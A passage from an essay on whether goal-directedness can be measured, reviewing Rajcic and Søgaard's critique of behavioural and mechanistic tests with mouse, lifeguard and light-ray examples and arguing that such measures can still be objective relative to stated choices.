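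Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither approach can measure goals objectively. Their main objection to behavioural tests is that the same behaviour fits both broad and narrow descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can add a condition to any of these descriptions and it will still fit everything the mouse has done so far. They also point out that if the maze has no cheese, no route is better than any other, so searching for cheese looks the same as walking at random. The mouse then scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines would score zero for the same reason, although they clearly had a goal.

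Competition causes a further problem. If two mice are after the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the other is guessing too. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become unmanageable, and that treating each mouse as if it were alone leaves out much of what explains its behaviour.

They think mechanistic tests do no better, because two systems can have the same goal and implement it in completely different ways. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing in its head represents cheese itself. To test the approach, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained other programs to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned, and these did no better than chance.

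This experiment is weak evidence. The programs were given only the raw weights, not the activity of a running network, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the programs themselves may be at fault. Sorting points into two groups is also very different from pursuing a goal. They also cite a more interesting study of mice, in which brain cells track progress through a task without representing a particular goal. But these cells still help guide the mouse to its goal, so the study may support the mechanistic approach as much as it undermines it.

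Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that when we measure goals, we learn about the relation between a system and the model we use to describe it. They are open to the reply that such measures can be useful even if goals are elusive in theory, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit.

Anyone who applies one of these tests with the same outcome, options and rival descriptions will get the same result. The result depends on those choices as a car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but neither is a matter of opinion. Dennett thought the same about how well the intentional stance works. If the outcome is reaching the swimmer and the swimmer's position varies, the methods of Orseau, MacDermott and Kenton and their colleagues all distinguish the lifeguard from the ray of light.

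Somebody still has to choose that outcome, because Fermat's principle holds wherever the ray ends. With the lifeguard, though, further experiments can narrow the choice. Suppose a boat picks up the swimmer while the lifeguard is still running, and a child starts to drown twenty metres away. If the lifeguard turns towards the child, she wasn't only trying to reach the first swimmer.
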